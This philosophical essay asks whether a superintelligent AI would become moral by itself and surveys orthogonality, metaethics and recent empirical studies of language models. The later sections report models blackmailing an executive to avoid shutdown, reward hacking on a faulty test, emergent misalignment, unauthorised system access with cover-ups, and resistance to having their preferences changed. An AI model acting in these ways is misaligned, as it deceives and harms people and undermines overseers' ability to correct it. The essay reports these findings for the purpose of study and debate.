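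In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, and "final goal" to mean a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. On this view, a superintelligence could devote itself to counting grains of sand or making as many paperclips as possible.

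In *Orthogonality*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a simple argument for the thesis. Someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed her family may find cubes boring, but she can still work out how to make a great many of them. Another mind could do the same calculations and simply act on the results. It could be just as intelligent as she is, and it would have no reason to stop because cubes are boring.

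A moral realist might reply that an AI clever enough to work out that evolution happened could also work out that some goals are not worth pursuing. Perhaps it could, but that is only the second step of the optimistic argument, which also requires the AI to care about what it has found out.

Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, and he says explicitly that it does not cover how easy it would be to give a superintelligence any particular goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* similarly presents it as a claim about the range of possible designs, which includes both AIs that make paperclips and AIs that are nice. A programmer could build a chess computer to lose, and it would need much the same skill as one built to win. But nearly all chess computers are built to win, because that is what people want.

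So even if a highly intelligent AI could have bad goals, it does not follow that it will. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people infer the second claim from the first and so exaggerate the danger of hostile AI. This criticism is fair when orthogonality is the only argument given, but Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares also make separate claims, which need their own evidence, about why bad goals are likely. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal than one with humanlike values, and Yudkowsky and Soares think current training methods tend to produce strange goals that nobody intended.

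If the orthogonality thesis is true, intelligence does not guarantee goodness. Intelligent AIs could still tend to be good, depending on how people make them.

### Would knowing what is right make an AI do it?

The third step depends on an old dispute about moral motivation. Internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is thereby moved, at least a little, to do it. Externalists hold that someone can make this judgement without being moved at all, because the motivation comes from something separate, such as a desire to do what is right.

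If the externalists are right, an AI could know every moral truth and ignore them all. It would act on them only if it also had the right desire, and more intelligence would not necessarily give it that desire.

Internalism helps the optimists less than it seems to, because on most versions other motives can outweigh the moral one. Suppose an AI judges that it ought to spare a forest, and this judgment gives it a motive of strength 1 to do so. If its desire for paperclips gives it a motive of strength 10 to clear the land for a factory, it will cut the trees down. Bostrom points out that strong enough desires of this kind would make orthogonality true even if beliefs can motivate by themselves.

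A stricter internalist might say that a true moral judgement always overrides other motives. That would secure the third step but make the second harder to defend. An anthropologist can learn which foods a society forbids without feeling that she must not eat them. An AI might likewise be able to say which acts are wrong without making moral judgements in the internalist's sense. The internalist can say that such an AI does not really grasp moral truth, but it could still be extremely good at achieving its goals. Bostrom similarly says that an agent could be excellent at planning yet lack some faculty it would need to understand moral facts fully.

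Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be better than people at working out which actions are moral. They write that it "could ace a written exam on ethics", but would choose its actions by asking a different question, such as how to make the most cubes. Chatbots can already give good answers to some moral questions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a chatbot that was asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research and refused for the obvious moral reasons. This is good evidence that a superintelligence would understand what people mean by "cure cancer", but weaker evidence about what it would care about.

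Yudkowsky used to believe that a superintelligence would automatically do what was right. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, an essay on Read the Sequences, he reconstructs the argument he accepted in 1997. If life has no meaning, every outcome is equally good, so building a superintelligence can do no harm. If life has a meaning, people have failed to find it for thousands of years and need a superintelligence to do so. Anyone who objects that the machine might wipe out humanity must therefore think either that this would be right or that nothing is right.

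The argument leaves out the possibility that there is a right thing to do and the machine does something else. Yudkowsky says he missed it because he thought of "should" as whatever makes a mind act, so any mind that worked out what it should do "would be bound by it". In the next essay, *That Tiny Note of Discord*, he says his mistake was to equate "right" with an argument that would persuade every possible mind. In effect, he had assumed a very strong form of internalism without noticing that it needed a defense.

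He also blames himself for not testing his own view as severely as other people's. By his account in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, he spent several years trying to bring about AI as fast as possible before he recognised that alignment "didn't come free". Anyone who still relies on strong internalism has to argue for it, although his change of mind does not show that it is false.

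### What do the different views of morality imply?

In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith describes Yudkowsky's later outlook as "deep atheism". Like an ordinary atheist, a deep atheist does not believe that a good God made the world, but also refuses to assume that nature, or intelligence, is on the side of the good. Carlsmith asks whether moral realists who expect reason to make AI good are still trusting in something like a god.

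He thinks this depends on what kind of realists they are. Some non-naturalists hold that moral truths have no contact with the natural world. If so, an AI would have no better way of discovering them than we do, and Street's argument about natural selection would apply to its training too. Its moral beliefs could be true only by luck. Carlsmith thinks that on this view we would have no more reason to trust our values than a machine that wanted only paperclips would have to trust its own.

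Other non-naturalists think that reason gives us some access to moral truth. They should expect different minds to converge on the same moral views, much as they would agree about mathematics. Carlsmith says they should expect aliens and AIs to agree with us about morality, "at least once we've all become smart enough". It would be hard to test this with AIs that learned from human writing, because they could agree with us just by copying us. Agreement from an AI that had never learned what people think about right and wrong would be much better evidence.

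Few moral realists conclude that an AI needs no training to behave well. Carlsmith says they more often allow that an AI might know what is good and not be moved by it, just as people can accept that they should give money to charity and still keep it. But then learning the moral truth would change an AI's beliefs and not necessarily its behavior, which removes most of the comfort that realism seemed to offer.

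Naturalism makes the second step easier. If Railton is right, what is moral depends on people's interests, and a superintelligence could become very good at finding out what those are. It might discover long before any doctor that a town's drinking water was making people ill. But a company hoping to hide the problem could use the same information. Carlsmith thinks that once realists give up non-naturalism, their view is hard to distinguish from Yudkowsky's, because everyone agrees that a superintelligence would know what people mean by "good".

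Some naturalists could say more about why the AI would care. If morality is enlightened self-interest, as Arvan suggests, a selfish AI would have reason to treat people fairly as long as doing so benefited it, which was also the condition for the two trading villages. An AI that people could neither help nor harm would have no such reason.

Anti-realists reject the first step, but they need not expect a bad AI. They think people's values come from their nature and upbringing, and an AI could acquire similar values from the way people make it. Two people who both care about suffering can reason together about how to reduce it, even if no independent truth requires them to care. But an AI that started with very different concerns could not come to share ours by discovering an independent moral truth, because on this view none exists.

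In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) warns that theories of human morality may not apply to AI without changes. He would credit an AI with an ethics of its own only if it could work out moral principles for itself, intend to follow them, and revise them when it found inconsistencies. An AI that met all three conditions would be doing more than repeating its makers' rules, but we could still find its principles appalling.

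### Would the true morality be good for people?

The fourth step is easy to overlook because people tend to assume that the true morality, whatever it is, must favor them. Hendrycks tests this assumption against three familiar theories.

The utilitarians Hendrycks considers want to maximise the total pleasure of all beings that can feel. If the energy and space that support one happy person could instead support a hundred equally happy digital minds, a powerful utilitarian AI might conclude that it should replace us. An AI that followed Kant's ethics would not kill people or lie to them, but Hendrycks thinks it might not care much whether their lives went well.

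John Rawls's theory looks safer. Rawls asks people to choose rules for their society without knowing what position they will have in it, which gives them a reason to protect whoever ends up worst off. But people who try this thought experiment rarely imagine that they might be an animal such as a cow, and Hendrycks fears that AIs might leave humans out in the same way.

Someone could answer that if replacing humanity really were right, we ought to accept it. But then the existence of moral truth would be no reason to feel safe, because an AI might bring about a change that was better overall, and so counted as moral progress, even though it was a disaster for every human alive.

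### Could an AI learn ethics by working out its goals?

Petersen's *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016) offers a more hopeful argument that doesn't start from independent moral truths. Its first example is the paperclip maker, whose goal leaves open whether staples count as paperclips. It also leaves open whether clips count if they are too small to hold paper, exist only in a computer simulation, or will never be used because the AI has turned all the people and paper into more clips. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so Petersen thinks an AI with a goal of any complexity would have to learn what its goal was.

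To learn that one version of a goal is better than another, the AI seems to need a standard to judge them by, and that standard would then be its real goal. Petersen answers that the AI can look for coherence, adjusting its beliefs and goals until they fit together. For example, it could not coherently aim both to make tiny paperclips and to make none.

He then argues that an agent's goals must also fit together over time. He borrows Street's example of Hortense, who cares about pain in the usual way, except that she never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. To save money on anaesthetic, she books a painful operation for a Tuesday. She knows that when the day comes she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Bostrom says that someone with such preferences could still be very intelligent. Petersen replies that Hortense keeps defeating her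 own plans, and that Bostrom himself thinks an intelligent agent would normally protect its goals from change.

An AI could also copy itself or build successors, so there might be no sharp line between its future self and another agent that shares its goals. Petersen thinks it would see its makers as part of the same chain of agents. To understand its own goal, it would ask why they wanted paperclips and realise that they wanted useful ones. Its makers' goals are in turn connected to other people's. In his view, an AI that tried to make all these goals fit together would be reasoning ethically.

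The move from successors to makers is the weakest part of the argument. An AI has a reason to want its successors to share its goals, because they can help achieve those goals. It does not have the same reason to adopt its makers' goals. A woman whose parents raised her to be a lawyer can understand exactly what they wanted and still become a musician. The AI might consult its makers' intentions when its goal is unclear, but it could also settle the question another way.

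Petersen accepts Allan Gibbard's point that someone could coherently want to maximise suffering. He also admits that his argument might not apply to an AI with a simple, exact goal, such as making as many objects as possible of one precise shape and alloy. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent, and agrees with Bostrom that people should be very careful.

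### Do values come with intelligence?

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He starts from what AI researchers call the frame problem, which is that an agent cannot consider everything that might happen next. Even in chess, 60 turns with about 30 possible moves each give around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences. An intelligent agent must therefore ignore nearly everything and concentrate on what is relevant. Heylighen thinks an agent's values determine what is relevant. Thirst, for example, makes an animal look for water and ignore most of the landscape.

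Language models learn what is relevant from human writing, and Heylighen argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge. A model completing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose something like "wrong", because that is how people usually write about killing. Heylighen thinks a model asked to design an efficient paperclip factory would never suggest using human flesh as a raw material. An AI that considered every possible way to make more paperclips would face the frame problem again and, he thinks, get nowhere.

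Heylighen is probably right that intelligence requires some way of deciding what matters, but this need not involve moral values. AlphaGo, a program that defeated the best human players of the board game Go, couldn't examine every possible game either. It learned which moves deserved attention and used this only to win. Heylighen can reply that the real world is far more complicated than a board game. But a confidence trickster acts in the real world, and he has to notice what matters to other people in order to defraud them.

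Heylighen's point about human writing is stronger, because it gives a reason to expect that AIs trained on it will start out closer to human values than a randomly chosen mind would. It doesn't show that they will improve on those values. A model trained only on what people had written by 1700 would probably have learned to treat slavery as normal. If today's models treat it as wrong, that is largely because the people who ended slavery changed what later generations wrote.

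Heylighen says this inheritance does not guarantee that a language model will always choose the morally better option, and he wants developers to train models to refuse harmful requests. For example, a user may want help with blackmail, or a model may suggest blackmail to help a user who is about to lose his job.

### Natural alignment

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) uses the term "natural alignment" for cases where an AI keeps the human values it was given even though nobody forces it to, or develops values like ours by itself. She thinks that if moral truths are like mathematical truths, humans and AIs have "a decent chance" of reaching the same ones. If there are no such truths, she thinks AIs might still arrive at similar norms because they face similar problems, just as sharks and dolphins evolved similar shapes separately. For example, any group that depends on cooperation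 will do badly if its members are free to kill one another.

The second way is an example of convergent evolution. Its weakness is that a rule against killing members of the group protects people only if AIs count them as members, and AIs would have less reason to do so once they no longer needed human help.

Sekatskaya also considers an AI that can rewrite itself and could delete its concern for people. She compares deleting it to taking a "Psychopathy Pill" that would stop us caring about babies. Most of us would refuse the pill, even for a reward, because we care about babies now and know what we might do to them afterwards. She suggests that an AI that truly cared about people would refuse for the same reason.

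This is a good explanation of how decent values could last, but not of how an AI would come to have them. It works equally well for bad values. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips should refuse a pill that would make it compassionate, since compassion would lead it to make fewer paperclips. Bostrom uses the same reasoning to argue that agents will usually resist changes to their final goals, whatever those goals are.

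Sekatskaya doesn't think natural alignment would be automatic either. The AI would have to be a free agent that identified with its values, and people would have to give it legal rights, including protection from being altered without its consent. Otherwise, she expects it to treat human values as rules imposed by force and to look for ways around them. Granting these rights would require deliberate political action, and granting them too early would be dangerous, because the AI's makers would not be allowed to correct its values if they turned out to be bad.

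### What would competition favour?

Hendrycks thinks that, left alone, AI is more likely to get worse than better. Natural selection can act on anything that varies, gets copied, and spreads at different rates depending on its traits. AIs fit this description because companies and armies will copy the ones that serve them best and abandon the rest. Suppose one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has more options and will sometimes make more money, so other companies may copy it.

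Such a change could happen quickly. In the earlier example, a norm with a slight advantage took 48 generations, or about 1,200 years, to spread to half of all societies. If companies replaced their AIs every month, 48 generations would take four years.

Hendrycks also doubts that the processes that made humans cooperative would protect us from AIs. People help those who can return the favour, but a superintelligence might need nothing from us. Animals help their relatives, but we are much more closely related to cows than to any machine. Groups whose members cooperate can defeat other groups, but a group of AIs might do better without slow human partners, so its members could become very considerate towards one another and still neglect us.

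His argument supports a tendency that other pressures could oppose. Customers may avoid an AI that lies to them, and courts can punish companies whose AIs break the law. People can also select for gentleness, as dog breeders have. But buyers can reward honesty only if they can recognise it, so an AI that deceives them successfully may sell as well as an honest one.

Hendrycks does not think the outcome is fixed. He wants developers to design AIs' motives carefully and governments to regulate them. He also suggests that cooperative AIs could join together to restrain selfish ones, much as hunter-gatherers did against anyone who tried to dominate them. He thinks each measure has flaws, so people would need to use several at once.

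## Do today's AI systems acquire good values without deliberate training?

Heylighen expects language models to absorb human values from human writing, and experiments on existing models partly test this. Developers make a language model in two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. After each prediction, the training software slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what it writes, to improve its predictions. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text, including a sermon or a ransom note.

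In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant. They train it on examples of good answers, then reinforce whichever of its own answers human raters or other AIs prefer. They also reward it for completing tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a program that passes a set of tests.

A model can pick up values in pretraining or in later training. The text used in pretraining includes attacks on slavery, defences of it, and a lot of science fiction about murderous machines. In later training, raters pass on their own ideas of what is rude or unfair, and a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat if cheating also passes them. Developers intend only some of these influences.

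Deliberate moral effort has strongly influenced even base models, because campaigners such as the abolitionists changed what later generations wrote. Experiments on base models can therefore show whether good values arise without effort by AI developers, but not whether they would arise if nobody had ever worked to promote them. Testing that would require a huge body of writing from a society without moral reformers, and none exists.

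### What do models learn from text alone?

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with their post-trained versions. They used moral foundations theory, co-developed by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They gave each model short scenes involving one of these concerns and recorded the model's internal activity. To find a pattern that represented care, for example, they subtracted the average activity for other scenes from the average for scenes about care.

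Yu and colleagues then tried the patterns on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern. Posts about a given concern, such as care, tended to match the pattern for that concern. The base models already made these distinctions, and post-training changed only parts of them. When they added one of the patterns to a model's activity as it worked, the model's moral judgements shifted in the expected direction, so it was using the distinctions and not just storing them.

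But a model can distinguish care from loyalty without being caring. Yu and colleagues could subtract a pattern as easily as add it. A model also needs to recognise cruelty to write a convincing villain. Pretraining seems to give models much of what they need to understand human morality, but that is different from making them act on it.

### Are larger models closer to human judgements?

If good values came with intelligence, larger models, which are generally more capable, should have better values. Two studies that compared models of different sizes with people seem to have conflicting results.

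In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model versions with 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters. The test came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The models judged up to 10,000 such dilemmas, which varied in nine ways, including the number of people at risk, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. For each model, Takemoto calculated how much each of the nine factors affected its choices, and then how far these nine numbers were from the human ones.

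Larger models were closer to people. The distance was roughly proportional to S^(−0.10), where S is the number of parameters, so making a model ten times larger reduces the distance by about 21 per cent. Halving the distance requires a model about 1,000 times larger. Size accounted for only about half of the variation between models, and models that reasoned at length before answering were closer to people than others of their size.

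*Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found the opposite trend. Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate, from 0 to 4, how wrong people's behaviour was in 116 short scenes. In one scene, a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a play. In another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis then compared the models' ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. At almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the Americans' ratings. These models put more weight on care, fairness and liberty, and less on loyalty and authority.

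Both findings can be correct, because the studies tested different things. A small model's choices may hardly depend on which group in the road is larger, while a bigger model saves the larger group, as most humans would. The bigger model may also rate joking about one's employer as less harmful than most Americans do. It would then match people better than the small model in Takemoto's test but worse in Kirgis's. The tests also used different groups of people for comparison, and Takemoto included some very small models, whose improvement with size may come partly from understanding the dilemmas better.

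Neither study measures how good a model's values are. Someone who thinks factory farming is a terrible wrong would not want an AI to match average opinion about it. The trend Kirgis found resembles the liberal trend that Huemer takes as evidence of moral truth. It would lend his argument some support if the models had reached liberal views independently, but they learned from overlapping collections of text. Models from the same company also gave similar ratings, which suggests that post-training had some influence, although Kirgis could not identify the cause.

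Takemoto's result doesn't show what happens without deliberate training either. Takemoto used post-trained versions of models where possible, because base models often answer questions unreliably. Once size was taken into account, a model's release date did not help predict its distance from people. This might mean that better training methods made little difference, but 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which is too short a period to tell.

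### Values that nobody chose

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues looked for values that developers had not tried to give their models. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, over many pairs. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property.

Mazeika and colleagues first checked whether the models' answers were consistent. A model's preferences are circular if it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose at random, its preferences would be circular in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, this happened in fewer than 1 per cent. The researchers could therefore give each outcome a score, which they call its utility, such that the model usually preferred the outcome with the higher score.

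The scores revealed some ugly preferences. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives saved and a and b are constants, and found the numbers of lives at which two countries had equal scores. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life. The model also ranked its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. If asked directly, it might deny valuing one country's people more than another's.

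Very likely no one at OpenAI wanted the model to value lives this way. It developed these preferences even though people had deliberately trained it to be helpful and harmless. So AI systems do acquire some values that no one tried to instil, but those values need not be good.

Although some things got worse with size, larger models were more strongly opposed to outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. They were also less willing to have their preferences changed later, as Bostrom's argument about goals would predict. Whether that is reassuring or dangerous depends on whether the model has good values. Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

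The larger models' preferences were also more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this is because the models' training data overlap, though a non-naturalist might hope that the models were converging on moral truth. Overlapping data could also lead models to converge on the prejudices it contains.

It is unclear how much these preferences matter, since a model forced to answer "A" or "B" may say something that has little to do with how it would act. Mazeika and colleagues checked this by asking open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. This makes the scores less likely to be meaningless, but the models were still only saying what they would do.

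### How easily do a model's values change?

In 2025 Jan Betley and his colleagues trained models on examples of computer code with security flaws. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises this experiment and the ones that followed. The models wrote bad code, and some of their answers to open-ended questions about power, harm and society also became hostile to human interests. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It differs from an ordinary failure of a model's safeguards because the model may still refuse direct requests for help with something harmful.

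Later experiments produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. It appeared in three families of models, Qwen, Llama and Gemma, and training only a very small addition to a model was enough to cause it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage is broad but uneven. They could partly predict which questions a model would answer badly by examining its internal activity before the harmful training, so what it had learned earlier still mattered.

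Schwitzgebel calls values magnetic if cultures stay near them or soon return to them. If good values were magnetic for AI, training a model on a little bad medical advice should not have such wide effects. But emergent misalignment also gives some reason for hope. The effects of harmful training may spread because the model has learned from human writing that different kinds of bad behaviour go together. If so, the effects of a small amount of good training might spread too.

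A model can also behave worse without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little human direction. In the basic set-up, an agent had to write a program, but one of the tests for checking it wrongly rejected correct code. The agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or break its instructions and cheat by writing code designed to pass that test.

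Only 7 per cent of agents running an OpenAI model cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's work, and told them that code which passed the tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. After that, 94 per cent of agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

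Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw a teammate's cheat also cheated. Vaid suggests that cheating spreads because an accepted cheat signals that the team tolerates it, and because any cheat, even a rejected one, shows other agents how to do it.

Warnings from honest agents helped more. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they saw one cheat and no warning. The number fell to 12 after one warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after a second. But when the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite the same kind of warning. Like the agents in Vaid's teams, people find it easier to break a rule when they see others get away with it.

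One model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, behaved well throughout. Agents running it saw a teammate's accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this, but tested only one Anthropic model. In another team's experiment, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with a faulty test, so the results may not apply to other kinds of wrongdoing.

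### What can deliberate training achieve?

Anthropic has studied how a model's behaviour changes when developers try to improve it. In earlier tests, it had put models in fictional situations that tempted them to do wrong. In one, a model working for a company learns from emails that an executive called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Some models tried to blackmail him.

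*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated the cause of this behavior. Most of the safety training for the Claude 4 models had consisted of ordinary conversations, in which the model could not send emails or take other actions by itself. Kutasov and colleagues think the unfamiliar situation made the model fall back on what it had learned in pretraining, so it treated the emails as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In a similar test, the model behaved worse if the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

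This is some of the best available evidence about what happens where deliberate training is missing. The test is imperfect because the models had received some safety training for other situations. But if the researchers' explanation is right, human writing gave the models a poor example in a situation that safety training had not covered.

To reduce misbehaviour, Kutasov and colleagues first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI had similar incentives to misbehave but did not. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its decision in terms of its values, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

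Training on a different kind of example worked about as well with much less text. In these examples, a user had an ethical problem and the AI gave advice, so the AI itself faced no temptation. Before training on them, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite its answers to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19 per cent. They conclude that teaching a model why some actions are better than others helps. They may be right, but the rewritten answers could also have been better in other ways, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the reasons.

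The researchers also gave models documents about the constitution, along with fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In one set of experiments this reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, though few of the stories had anything to do with blackmail. They were deliberately adding to the moral examples a model learns from, much as campaigners against slavery did for human readers.

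Training can also make a model look better than it is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitations of these tests, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in them. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. Opus 4.5 scored zero on the blackmail tests too, so no one could have seen this difference from the scores alone.

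Other developers have had mixed results. According to Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations, and its behaviour improved on a wide range of other tests. Samyani and Jozdien repeated this with GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI has made public, and also found broad improvement, but their results with other models were much weaker. They suspect that their training examples were not good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

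Anthropic's researchers don't think the problem is solved. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice examples, because Kutasov and colleagues found that most of the obvious methods worked badly and a few worked well. They also say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating.

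### Does better reasoning bring better behaviour?

The strongest AI systems can now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet they still sometimes do things their developers consider plainly wrong. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Another Claude model took unauthorised actions online in a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic had switched off some safeguards for these tests and partly blames its own security practices, but it also blames the models' "motivated reasoning" and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Lindsey adds that AI systems have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

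These cases don't prove the orthogonality thesis, which concerns almost any level of intelligence, not just the present one. An optimist can say that moral insight will come when AI is more intelligent. But non-naturalists often compare moral knowledge with mathematics, because they think people know both by reason. If the comparison is good, we might expect a system that is better than nearly everyone at mathematics to show unusual moral insight already. The optimist then needs to explain why moral insight takes so much more intelligence than mathematics.

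A lack of knowledge may not be the main problem. In one of the blackmail tests, the model wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail", called this an ethical grey area, and went ahead because it had been told to serve American interests. It seems to have known what people would think of its action, but this didn't move it enough to stop. A strict internalist could reply that calling something a grey area isn't judging it wrong. Models' written reasoning can also omit the causes of what they do. Still, the example fits the externalist's claim that someone can know the moral objection to an act and do it anyway.

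There is also evidence that models' behaviour has improved as they have become more capable. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub (2025), considers most current models "pretty well aligned". If he had to choose, he would probably prefer the values that Claude 3 Opus would reach after ideal reflection to those of an average person. But he is very worried about future models.

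Developers have put more work into alignment as their models have grown more capable, so either the alignment work or the greater capability could explain the improvement. To separate the two, researchers could train models of several sizes on the same text, with just enough post-training to make them answer questions and use tools, and none meant to improve their values. If the larger models behaved better in situations like the one with Kyle, that would be evidence that capability helps by itself. It would not show that capability is enough to produce good values, and all the models would still have learned from people who had argued about right and wrong for thousands of years.

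## Would moral progress continue by itself once AI is powerful?

An AI that does exactly what its owners want will carry out their bad wishes as well as their good ones. If Caribbean planters in 1780 had owned obedient machines that could guard their slaves and track down runaways, slavery would have been easier to maintain. So even if developers learn to make AI do what people want, moral progress will still depend on whether people come to want better things.

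In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse ask whether humanity will reach a "mostly-great" future, one that achieves most of the value it could. This is a much stricter test than whether moral progress continues, because the world could become far better than it is now and still fail it.

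MacAskill and Moorhouse, who posts as finm, think such a future is a narrow target because people would have to get many things right at once, including how they treat digital minds and share out resources in space. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025) compares the value of the future to a product of many factors. If there were ten factors and people did 80 per cent as well as possible on each, the future would have only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent, of the value it could have had. If the factors added up instead, it would have 80 per cent, so the result depends heavily on the assumption that they multiply.

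One way to hit a narrow target is for most people to aim at it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". It requires most people with power to understand what makes a future good and to significantly want to bring that future about. They must also want whatever turns out to be best. A woman who fights poverty because she thinks it is the most important cause has this motive only if she would switch causes if she learned that another mattered more.

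### Does past moral progress predict more?

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that prevailing views on slavery, democracy and the position of women have improved, but Forethought offers three explanations for this improvement that give no reason to expect more.

- There may have been a single wave of liberal change that could easily have gone another way. If Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, modern values might be much more authoritarian. One lucky wave does not make another likely.
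- Liberal values may suit industrial and post-industrial economies, perhaps because liberal societies do better economically. That advantage could disappear once machines do the work and human labour has no economic value.
- Globalisation may have pushed countries to adopt similar values, because this makes trade easier and war less likely. The same pressure would spread bad values if the most powerful countries held them.

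The essay doesn't test these explanations against one another, and more than one could be partly true. If Huemer is right that people are gradually coming to see moral truths, we should expect further progress. But as Hopster and Cofnas argue, the liberal trend could have happened without such insight.

Even if something did cause moral progress in the past, it might not work on the problems that remain. Farmed animals cannot campaign for themselves, and people may be able to design digital minds that never complain and even enjoy servitude that is still wrong.

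Present agreement is also weak evidence of future agreement. Almost everyone values health and wealth, but these are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support building a hospital today. With far more advanced technology, the first might want to fill the world with beings in constant bliss, and the second might consider that a waste.

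MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to two people walking from the same place. After 10 metres each, they must still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be far apart. If moral reflection is a random walk, the typical distance between two people's views is √2 times the distance of either from the start, and both distances keep growing. This assumes that nothing draws the two towards the same conclusion, which many moral realists deny.

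In the discussion under MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary of the essay, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), a reader called OscarD gave two reasons to expect more moral progress. As people become richer and happier, they may have more time and energy to think about ethics. And the few who actively look for moral truth may slowly influence everyone else.

Moorhouse replied that thinking about ethics still has to compete with other ways of spending free time, as the lives of the very rich show. He also doubted that better moral views are always more persuasive, since bad ideas can spread more easily. OscarD answered that even if truth and persuasiveness were unrelated, people looking for the truth would push views somewhat towards it. That seems right, but a small push takes a long time to have much effect. In the earlier example, a weak pull towards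 moral truth took about 2,500 years to match the effect of chance.

### Would moral truth bring people together?

MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought argue that moral convergence is doubtful whether or not moral realism is true. If realism is true, people with superintelligent help are more likely to reach the same moral beliefs. But the two expect the correct morality to strike most people as weird, even alien, so people might not want to follow it. If moral beliefs motivate by themselves, as internalists think, people may avoid learning what they ought to do, much as some avoid being lectured about charity. If they don't, as externalists think, people may learn what they ought to do without changing how they act.

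This argument works best against non-naturalism. If Railton is right that morality depends on people's interests, the moral truth might look fairly familiar. People could still be unwilling to act on it, because a near-best future might require them to give up most of what they own. That is far more than Britain gave up to end the slave trade.

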